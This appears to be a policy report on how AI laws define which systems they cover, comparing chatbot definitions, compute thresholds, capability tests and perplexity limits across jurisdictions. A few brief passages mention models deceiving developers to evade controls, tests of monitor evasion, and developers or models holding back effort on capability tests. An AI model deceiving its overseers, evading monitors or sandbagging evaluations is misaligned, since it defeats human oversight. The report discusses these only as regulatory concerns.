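# Defining Regulated AI Systems by Observable Behavior, Capability or Compute

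## How an AI law decides which systems it covers

Laws on artificial intelligence rarely cover every AI system. A legislature that wants to protect children from harmful chatbots, or to make the builders of the most powerful models publish their safety plans, has to separate those systems from the spam filters and navigation apps that also use AI. It does this with a scope test, which usually starts with a definition containing several conditions (lawyers call each one a limb), followed by a list of exclusions that exempt some systems meeting the definition. The law's duties bind only the companies whose systems fall within scope.

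A conduct rule regulates a particular output or act, whatever kind of system produced it. Illinois enacted one, HB 1806, in 2025. Gluck and Fryc explain in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) that it applies to any AI system used to provide therapy that requires a licensed professional. The law does not define chatbots separately, so a company cannot avoid it by arguing that its product is not one.

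Many statutes combine a test of which systems are covered with rules on what those systems may do. In October 2026 New York enacted a law against a dozen "unsafe AI companion features", among them flattery, encouragement of secrecy and the suggestion that the chatbot is a real person with emotions. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the ban applies when a companion chatbot interacts with a child under 18. A companion chatbot is roughly one that keeps up a personal relationship with its user, though the exact legal definition varies by statute. A chatbot must meet the definition before the ban applies, so a flattering message from one that doesn't meet it does not break this law.

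Most scope tests for AI rest on one of four things:

- **Compute.** A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training a model. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, meaning the most powerful ones, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- **Capability.** A capability-based definition turns on what a system is able to do, whether or not it does it. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs".
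- **Behavior.** A behavior-based definition turns on what people can observe a system doing in use, such as remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings, two of the signs in New York's 2025 law on AI companions.
- **Purpose.** A purpose-based definition turns on what a company designed, marketed or primarily used the system for. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cover chatbots that their makers design or market as companions.

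Compute, purpose, capability and behavior differ in who can check them, and when. The developer knows the compute from its own records once training ends, while outsiders mostly have to estimate it. Evidence of purpose can be found in design documents and advertising. Checking for a capability means trying to elicit it from the system. Behavior has to be observed while the system is working with real users or convincing stand-ins.

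Capability is also easy to confuse with propensity, which is how often a system does something under stated conditions. Suppose a tester asks an assistant to play a devoted boyfriend and it does so convincingly. That one success establishes the capability, but not how often the assistant would take on the role without being asked. To find out, the tester might read 10,000 ordinary conversations and find the behavior in three, a rate of 0.03%. The rate could be far higher with lonely users or after a month of daily chats, even though the capability would be the same.

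State legislators have drafted rules based on capability and rules based on observed behavior. Connecticut forbids companies to offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson note in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). On its face, that wording could cover a bot that almost never behaves badly. By contrast, a frontier model bill before the Nebraska Legislature has a clause on models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls. The clause excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a laboratory demonstration of that kind would not be enough.

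### Who has to comply

Legislators also have to choose whom to bind, and the difference between a model and a system affects that choice. A model is the trained network, in effect a very large file of numbers. Users interact with a system, which combines the model with an interface, usually some written instructions, and perhaps a memory of past conversations. A persona prompt is a set of instructions that gives a model a character or role without changing the numbers inside it. One model can run inside thousands of systems, and those systems can treat their users quite differently.

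The developer is whoever trained the model. The operator is the business that makes a chatbot available to users, and it may never have trained a model. State chatbot laws generally regulate the operator. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, compared the laws that 11 states had passed by June 2026 with a twelfth then awaiting signature in Hawaii. All of them regulate the entity that deploys the chatbot to the public, regardless of who supplied the underlying model. In SB 243, for example, the operator is whoever "makes a companion chatbot platform available" to a user in California, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. Frontier laws tend to regulate the developer instead. The Nebraska frontier bill defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a model or has begun to train one.

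Small changes in wording can make it unclear whom a law covers. A bill before the Iowa Legislature in February 2026 defined an operator as a person who "develops and makes" a conversational AI service available to the public. A company that builds an app around somebody else's model has arguably developed a service, if not a model. A business that rents a finished chatbot and puts it on its website could argue that it has developed neither. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* on a similar chatbot bill records an amendment that avoids this problem by defining the operator as "a person who makes available" the service, without mentioning development.

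Binding the operator gives users and regulators an obvious party to hold responsible, but it also puts the duty on a business that may know little about the product. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, warns that those who license a chatbot from a supplier may have limited visibility into and control over its full capabilities and design. This is a problem under any definition, but especially under one that depends on what the chatbot can do.

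### Eleven ways to define a chatbot

American state legislatures have tried more definitions than anyone else in the last two years. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection and AI governance nonprofit, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, plus three federal proposals, in *The Chatbot Moment* (March 2026). About half of the bills dealt specifically with companion chatbots. The Forum's Gluck and Fryc sorted the definitions into eleven types under three terms: chatbots, companion chatbots and mental health chatbots. The table gives example bills as they were worded in February 2026.

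| Term | Type of definition | What brings a system in | Example bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Simulated conversation | Any automated system that simulates conversation, possibly including old scripted ones | Vermont H 783, Massachusetts S 264 |
| Chatbot | Simulated conversation with AI | The same, but only if the system uses AI, often generative AI | Maine LD 2162, Nebraska LB 939 |
| Chatbot | Open-ended | Accepts open-ended input and produces content that nobody fixed in advance | Iowa HSB 611, Missouri HB 2032 |
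| Chatbot | Public-facing | Open to the general public, with a long list of exclusions | Hawaii SB 3001, Arizona HB 2311 |
| Chatbot | Risk and scale | Human-like responses, likely use by minors and at least 1 million monthly users | Utah HB 286, Nebraska LB 1083 |
| Companion chatbot | Capability | Able to simulate a social relationship, whatever the marketing | California SB 243, Kentucky HB 227 |
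| Companion chatbot | Behavior | Retains information about earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions and sustains personal dialogue | New York S-3008C, Michigan SB 760 |
| Companion chatbot | Intent | Designed or marketed to simulate a personal relationship | Federal GUARD Act, Virginia SB 796 |
| Mental health chatbot | AI in therapy | Any AI that someone uses to provide licensed therapy | Illinois HB 1806, West Virginia HB 4770 |
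| Mental health chatbot | Therapeutic purpose | Intentionally designed or modified to give counseling or similar support | Alabama HB 324, Oklahoma HB 4083 |
| Mental health chatbot | Therapy-like interaction | Talks like a therapist and leads users reasonably to believe they are getting treatment | Pennsylvania HB 2100, Louisiana SB 5 |

The three companion models correspond to three of the four kinds of scope test, though the Forum calls purpose "intent". Other rows fit less neatly. A threshold of a million monthly users concerns a product's reach, and the Pennsylvania and Louisiana bills depend partly on what users believe. The Illinois entry is closer to a conduct rule than to a scope test. None of the eleven types uses training compute. A bill can also nest one definition inside another. The GUARD Act first defines a chatbot by its open-ended input and output, then identifies companions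 among chatbots by design or marketing.

Which of these definitions a law uses determines whether it covers general assistants, the chatbots that companies offer for many tasks, even though lawmakers often had companion apps in mind. A capability definition may well cover them. The Future of Privacy Forum expects such wording to cover some general assistants, tutoring tools and wellness apps even when companionship is not their main function. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, likewise think it likely that some general-purpose chatbots fall under California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, which keeps SB 243's definition. Operators of chatbots that meet this definition will have to assess risks before release and undergo independent audits if they admit children. Most of the new obligations start on July 1, 2027.

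The lawsuits behind this legislation involve both companion chatbots and general-purpose ones. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 cases over alleged harms from chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with a chatbot from Character.AI, a company whose users create and talk to AI characters. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. A law limited to products sold as companions would be aimed at services like Character.AI and might miss ChatGPT altogether. NPR also found that some laws enacted in 2026 contain language that will exempt most of the most popular chatbots.

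A law's reach is hard to judge from its opening definition, because a broad definition with a large exclusion may cover less than a narrow definition with none. Eichen and Leong put Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in their broadest group because those states cover any publicly accessible conversational AI service that primarily simulates human conversation, and do not require a lasting relationship. Tobey and colleagues would add Connecticut. In March 2026, when the Colorado and Idaho laws were still bills, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that both excluded chatbots housed within another service, which could have exempted Google and Meta.

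The number of bills has kept growing, and by November 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed nearly 126 in 37 states. The late-August version of the tracker, which Gluck and Fryc compile, listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states, and later signings in California and New York bring the total to at least 18. Other counts are lower because they cover fewer kinds of law. Tobey and colleagues, for example, count 12 states because they include only companion chatbot laws and treat statutes on mental health chatbots, such as Utah's, as a separate group.

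### Three invented products

Three invented products make it easier to see how the definitions differ in practice.

Product A is a general assistant like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Its model has 400 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), and the developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens (word fragments). The developer also operates the app and advertises it as a help with work and study. People use it to draft letters, fix code and plan meals, and some tell it about personal matters such as their divorces. The app saves details about users from one conversation to the next.

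Product B is a companion app run by a small business. The business started with an open model, whose weights (parameters) anyone can download. The model has 8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The business then fine-tuned the model by training it further on a smaller set of affectionate dialogues to change how it behaves. A persona prompt gives the companion a name and a life story. The model's developer has no part in the app and may not know that it exists.

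Product C is the customer service bot on a garden furniture shop's website. The shop pays for access to A's model and has not trained or fine-tuned it, so product C runs on the same weights as product A. The shop's persona prompt tells the model to be a cheerful assistant called Sam who tracks parcels, arranges returns and answers questions about stock.

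## Definitions by training compute

The sizes of the models behind products A and B are enough to estimate how much computation went into training them. The usual estimate for a language model is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Predicting the token takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working backward through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

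- Product A: 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations
- Product B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The estimate assumes that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models the estimate should count only the active parameters. If A's model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its total would fall to 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

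A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they actually reach and the length of the run. Suppose A's developer used 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they averaged 40% of that speed. They would take about 69 days to perform 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. FLOP here refers to the total number of operations, while FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of how fast a chip or data center is.

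A compute threshold is simple to apply. The developer adds up the operations used to train the model and compares the total with the number in the law. If the total is higher, the model falls into a legal category that carries certain duties, though sometimes these duties also depend on the company's size.

### The enacted thresholds

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models, which it defines by their generality and their competence at a wide range of tasks. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines that added a rough numerical indicator. A model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The models behind A and B both exceed that threshold, so their developers have duties such as publishing a summary of the training data. The business that fine-tuned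 B's model would normally become a provider only if its fine-tuning used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines these as models with high-impact capabilities, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Product A's model used nearly five times that amount, so its developer would have to assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents.

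The developer can contest the presumption. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. It might, for example, submit test results far behind those of the leading models. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold, using criteria other than compute.

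California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning by the developer toward the total. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and it must then also publish a safety framework. According to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025), legislators raised the revenue figure from $100 million while the bill was pending and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from its scope.

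New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, revenue matters in both states only for the "large" category, so a company with little revenue that exceeds the compute threshold still has the basic duties. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its enforcement decree also uses 10²⁶, but it requires in addition that the system rely on the most advanced technology and be able to affect people's lives, safety or basic rights seriously and widely.

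| Law | Compute line | Further test | Product A's model | Product B's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ (indicative) | Generates language, or images or video from text | Covered | Covered |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Developer may rebut the presumption | Covered | Not covered |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Not covered | Not covered |
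| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | Advanced technology and serious, wide impact | Not covered | Not covered |

The same model is therefore in the EU's strictest class for general-purpose models but is not covered by the frontier laws of California, New York and South Korea. The developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion to exceed 10²⁶ operations without adding parameters. Few companies outside the United States and China train at that scale. Schwab and colleagues used published estimates to place both Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada below 10²⁶ as of July 2026.

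### The federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress as of early December, none of which is law.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. The printed bill has "10✖26", which is literally 260, but the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended figure. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

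The July text sorts frontier developers into tiers by their gross revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including affiliates. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large developers also need a safety framework and an annual audit, and very large ones must retain a licensed outside verifier. A blog post on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, puts about five companies in the top tier.

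The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act have described the bills' scope in more general terms. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes SAFE AI as setting safety requirements for "frontier" AI but gives no number. Don Beyer, another sponsor, said in the same November announcement that they were still seeking input on the text. Senator Adam Schiff's release on MONITOR, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill as oversight of "the most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development.

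MONITOR would require approval before an advanced model is released, so its definition of an advanced model would determine which models a company may release without approval. Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE AI would let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require developers to keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of the main inputs, so the government could end up restricting it as well as using it to choose whom to regulate.

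### The case for a compute threshold

Legislators count operations because compute is a rough guide to capability. Models trained with more compute and more data have generally been more capable. Most defenders of the measure acknowledge that it is indirect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, calls compute thresholds pragmatic, "albeit indirect", and supports them because they are objective and allow early intervention.

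A definition based on training compute can apply before a model exists, which is hard to achieve with any other kind of definition. A capability test, for example, requires a trained model. A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training begins, and can calculate the training compute from them at that point. The EU can therefore ask for notice as soon as a developer knows it will cross the threshold, and the American definitions can include companies that have only begun a training run.

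A threshold is also easy to apply, both for regulators and for the thousands of companies far below it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this a central argument, on the grounds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year. Other companies can establish with a single multiplication that the rules do not apply to them.

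Disputes should also be rare, except near a threshold. If the estimate for product A were off by up to 30% in either direction, the true figure would lie between about 3.4 × 10²⁵ and 6.2 × 10²⁵, which is still above the EU's systemic-risk threshold and below California's. It would be much harder to settle whether A "meets a user's social needs". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned before SB 53 passed, says that companies running data centers may be able to verify a developer's figure independently.

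The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that states should keep to one definition because developers could otherwise face a dozen different sets of rules. A compute threshold is easier for states to copy exactly than a description of a dangerous model.

### How a threshold goes out of date

Better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less computation. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate held, a result that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ after a little over two years. At the same rate, Product A's developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations within about nine months and stay under the California threshold.

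Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or increased tenfold in 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, including some no longer close to the frontier. Ansari notes a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. At that threshold, product A would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk.

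Because of these trends, a legislature that wants to regulate only the few largest developers has to keep raising the threshold, while one that wants to regulate every model above a certain level of danger has to keep lowering it as training becomes more efficient. The July FRONTIER text directs the regulator to take efficiency gains into account but allows it only to raise the threshold. Congress would have to pass a new law to lower it.

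California's legislators kept the power to decide which developers the bill covered. The California Assembly analysis shows that they removed the Attorney General's power to adjust this and substituted an annual report from the state's Department of Technology. The EU Commission can amend the threshold in the EU's AI Act, though Ansari points out that the Act has no automatic formula for doing so. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes an intermediate approach, in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency issues a more technical one that it can update.

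Updating the threshold does little to address distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a company trains an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens written by a frontier model. By the usual formula, this takes 4.8 × 10²² operations, less than half of even the EU's 10²³ indicator, yet the small model may gain much of the larger model's skill. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans, lists distillation among the developments that could make compute thresholds obsolete. The EU also counts computation spent on generating synthetic training data, which brings the total somewhat closer to reflecting the small model's capability. The version of RAISE that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier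 model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Computation can also move from training to use. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and tend to do better on hard problems when they write more of it. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer from product A takes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. The training total is 4.8 × 10²⁵ in both cases. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the main compute thresholds, finds that none of them covers computation at the time of use. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list heavy computation at the time of use among the ways to build a model with frontier capabilities below the threshold, along with fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an existing model.

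### Who checks the figure

Developers report training compute themselves, so even a precise figure may be wrong. Ansari found no independent technical mechanism in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom for confirming that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. A developer could omit an experimental run or argue that a later round of training belongs to a different model.

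Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents, for how long and with how much power, because they bill for it. Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as currently deployable, but each provider sees only its own customers, and a developer that owns its data centers has no outside provider. Chips that securely count their own operations would provide better evidence, but they would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

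Distributed training makes outside checks harder. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that training thresholds work only if training a dangerous model requires a large, monitored cluster of chips, and if models below the threshold stay safe. Splitting a run among many small clusters weakens the first condition, because someone monitoring a single cluster would see nothing unusual. Regulators could start monitoring at a smaller cluster size, but this would make tracking more intrusive. Splitting a run doesn't change whether a model crosses the threshold, since the total number of operations is the same, but a developer might not report the run.

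Lying about training compute would be risky for a large company with auditors, employees and a public product, and most plausible reporting errors would not change whether a model is regulated. Self-reporting is less reliable when a model's compute is just under the threshold or when a developer wants to stay hidden.

### Use as a filter

Few defenders of compute thresholds now want regulators to rely on them alone. The California report concludes that they may work best as an initial filter, an inexpensive way to find developers who may deserve closer scrutiny. *Beyond Training* also keeps them as a pre-screen. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests keeping compute as the trigger but using capability tests to adjust the threshold over time.

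Using a compute threshold to select models for closer review addresses the complaint that the threshold covers harmless models, since a regulator can exempt them after review. It addresses distillation less well, because a capable small model below the threshold is never reviewed unless the law has another way to include it, as the EU's does.

### Regulating the company instead

Another response is to define which developers are regulated rather than which models. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) argues that models are a poor target for regulation because powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and much of their capability comes from that combination and from the computing power used to run it. A rule that applied to the company would cover all of these, and regulators would not have to decide where one model ends and the next begins. It would also cover a distilled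 model if the same company made it.

According to the Reason Foundation, Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending thresholds instead of a compute threshold. It covers a developer if it spent at least $100 million over the previous year and one of its models cost $5 million or more.

The California report judges generic developer-level thresholds to be generally undesirable in the current landscape. Much depends on what the threshold measures, and revenue is a bad measure for young laboratories, which can raise billions from investors before they sell anything. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that a rich laboratory with no revenue could train frontier models and have no obligations under the act, and credits the FRONTIER bill with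 fixing this.

FRONTIER only partly fixes this problem, because its lowest tier has no revenue test but its large tier requires both revenue and spending. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on AI and earned nothing would have to report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an annual audit. A spending test alone would close that gap, though it would still miss a small company that buys a powerful model or makes one by distillation. The hybrids in California, New York and the FRONTIER bill use compute to identify the model and the developer's finances to determine how demanding the duties are. They seem a reasonable compromise for laws about catastrophic risk.

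### Compute and companionship

None of these arguments is about companion chatbots, which the frontier bills mostly do not cover. In *US Federal*, a guide to the draft Great American AI Act, the law firm DLA Piper expected state laws on companion chatbots to survive the draft's limits on state regulation.

Training compute could not identify a companion. Suppose the business behind product B fine-tuned its model on 20 million tokens of affectionate dialogue. By the same formula, that took about 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a millionth of the original training compute. The persona prompt, which gives the companion a name and life story, took no training at all. Products A and C run on the same weights and so have the same training total, although people talk to one about their divorces and use the other to track parcels. A companion law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover none of the three products.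 At 10²³ it would cover all three, and at 10²⁵ it would cover the garden shop's parcel bot but not the companion.

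## Definitions by what a system is able to do

When a definition uses the words "capable of," coverage is easier to prove than to disprove. If a statute covers any chatbot capable of keeping up a romance, one transcript of a chatbot doing so proves that chatbot is covered. A thousand transcripts of it declining are much weaker evidence that it isn't, because a different request or a more patient user might have succeeded.

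The number of attempts also matters. If a chatbot does something in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a behavior occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a tester who tries 100 has a 9.5% chance of seeing it. The chance is 63% with 1,000 conversations and over 99% with 5,000. Two testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same product because one tried more conversations. If people had a million such conversations a day, the behavior would occur about 1,000 times daily.

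Legislators have also used this wording outside chatbot laws. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the state has since revised, covered systems "capable of altering" an important decision about a person. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* contrasts this with the narrower employment rules in Connecticut's SB 5, which depend on whether a tool's output "meaningfully alters" the outcome. An employer who buys a scoring tool but ignores its scores has a good argument that the tool isn't covered under Connecticut's wording, but a poor one under Colorado's.

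### Elicitation

Whether testers find a capability depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Testers might reword the request, show the model worked examples, let it reason longer or give it tools such as a web browser. They might also switch off its safety filters or fine-tune it to stop refusing. If any of these methods works, the model has the capability, but if they all fail, a method the testers did not try might still reveal it.

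Outside testers often can't use the stronger methods. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about how that Anthropic model was tested, warned that evaluators with shallow access may miss dangerous capabilities that users later find, because users have much more time and can try techniques invented after the test. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off.

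Statutes seldom specify how easily a user must be able to elicit a capability for it to count. Sam, the garden shop's assistant in product C, might at first refuse to discuss a customer's loneliness, then do so after a page of coaxing. A court deciding whether Sam is "capable of" companionship would have to choose whether to judge it by what ordinary customers can get from it or by what a determined expert could.

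How a capability should be tested depends on the harm. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will work hard to get it, so testers should work hard to elicit it too. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models (2025), testers should match the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage. A lonely teenager is unlikely to fine-tune a model but may well talk to it every night for months, so a test for companionship should allow for long conversations more than for technical skill.

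### High-impact capabilities in the EU

The strictest duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", and exceeding the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve, so a model that met it in 2024 could fall well short by the end of 2026 without having changed.

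Article 51 also lets the European Commission designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. In doing so, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use
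- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it has access to
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end users

Only the item on benchmarks and evaluations directly measures how well a model performs. Parameters, data and compute are inputs to training, and the last two items concern how widely people use the model. The annex doesn't assign weights to the items or set passing scores.

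That flexibility lets the Commission designate models that a compute threshold misses. A distilled model trained with 10²⁴ operations is well below the presumption's threshold, but strong test results and thousands of business customers could justify designating it. The flexibility also makes designation harder to predict. Product A's developer can calculate its training compute before training starts, but it has no comparable way to calculate how the Commission would weigh seven criteria.

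### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Some researchers would like a single number that measures capability as simply as FLOP measures compute. Benchmarks are poor candidates because models eventually master them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that many benchmarks have become obsolete, while perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, has held up well. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for using perplexity to compare models across companies and to inform shared safety standards.

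A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate perplexity, a tester takes a text of N tokens and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose the text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The product of these is 0.01, so the log-perplexity is −ln(0.01)/4, or about 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A better model would have a lower score. If it gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, its log-perplexity would be about 0.58 and its perplexity about 1.8.

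OpenAI published log-perplexities for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of data from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

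Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. He has not said where the first limit should be or when it should start, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The commitments would be voluntary, but a legislature could use the same kind of limit to define which systems it regulates.

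Perplexity improves when training methods do, which gives it one clear advantage over a compute threshold. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. Models that advanced the frontier can therefore fall below the threshold that California and New York use.

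Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a reply on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data and shares Anthropic's own, but objects that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal gives these results:

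| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Log-perplexity also failed to distinguish three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which had nearly identical values but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that perplexity tends to indicate a model's minimum capabilities but not its maximum. A limit on perplexity could also push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

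Developers could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that appear in the test text. Subtler tricks would also work. In the four-token example, cutting the last probability from 0.1 to one in a million raises the perplexity from 3.2 to about 56. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or train the model a little further to elicit what its developer had hidden. It may still be unclear what counts as gaming, since a company can have honest reasons to change how it splits text into tokens.

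Companies' scores are also not comparable with one another, because their tokens and test data differ. A law would need a common test text and someone to run the test, which Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could arrange fairly easily. They would still welcome a limit on perplexity even though it ignores later training, which they see as a reason to add other limits. Ivanov's estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough idea of how much a perplexity limit would miss. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). It is uncertain whether this holds for the leading closed models.

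Kaplan would rather combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination seems a better basis for a legal definition than perplexity alone, but it would bring back the elicitation problem, because a developer could hold back effort on the tests. None of these measures is meant to identify a companion, and Products A and C would have the same perplexity because they share the same weights.

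### California's SB 243, phrase by phrase

The best-known capability definition of companion chatbots is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). It is a single sentence, and several of its phrases are open to dispute.

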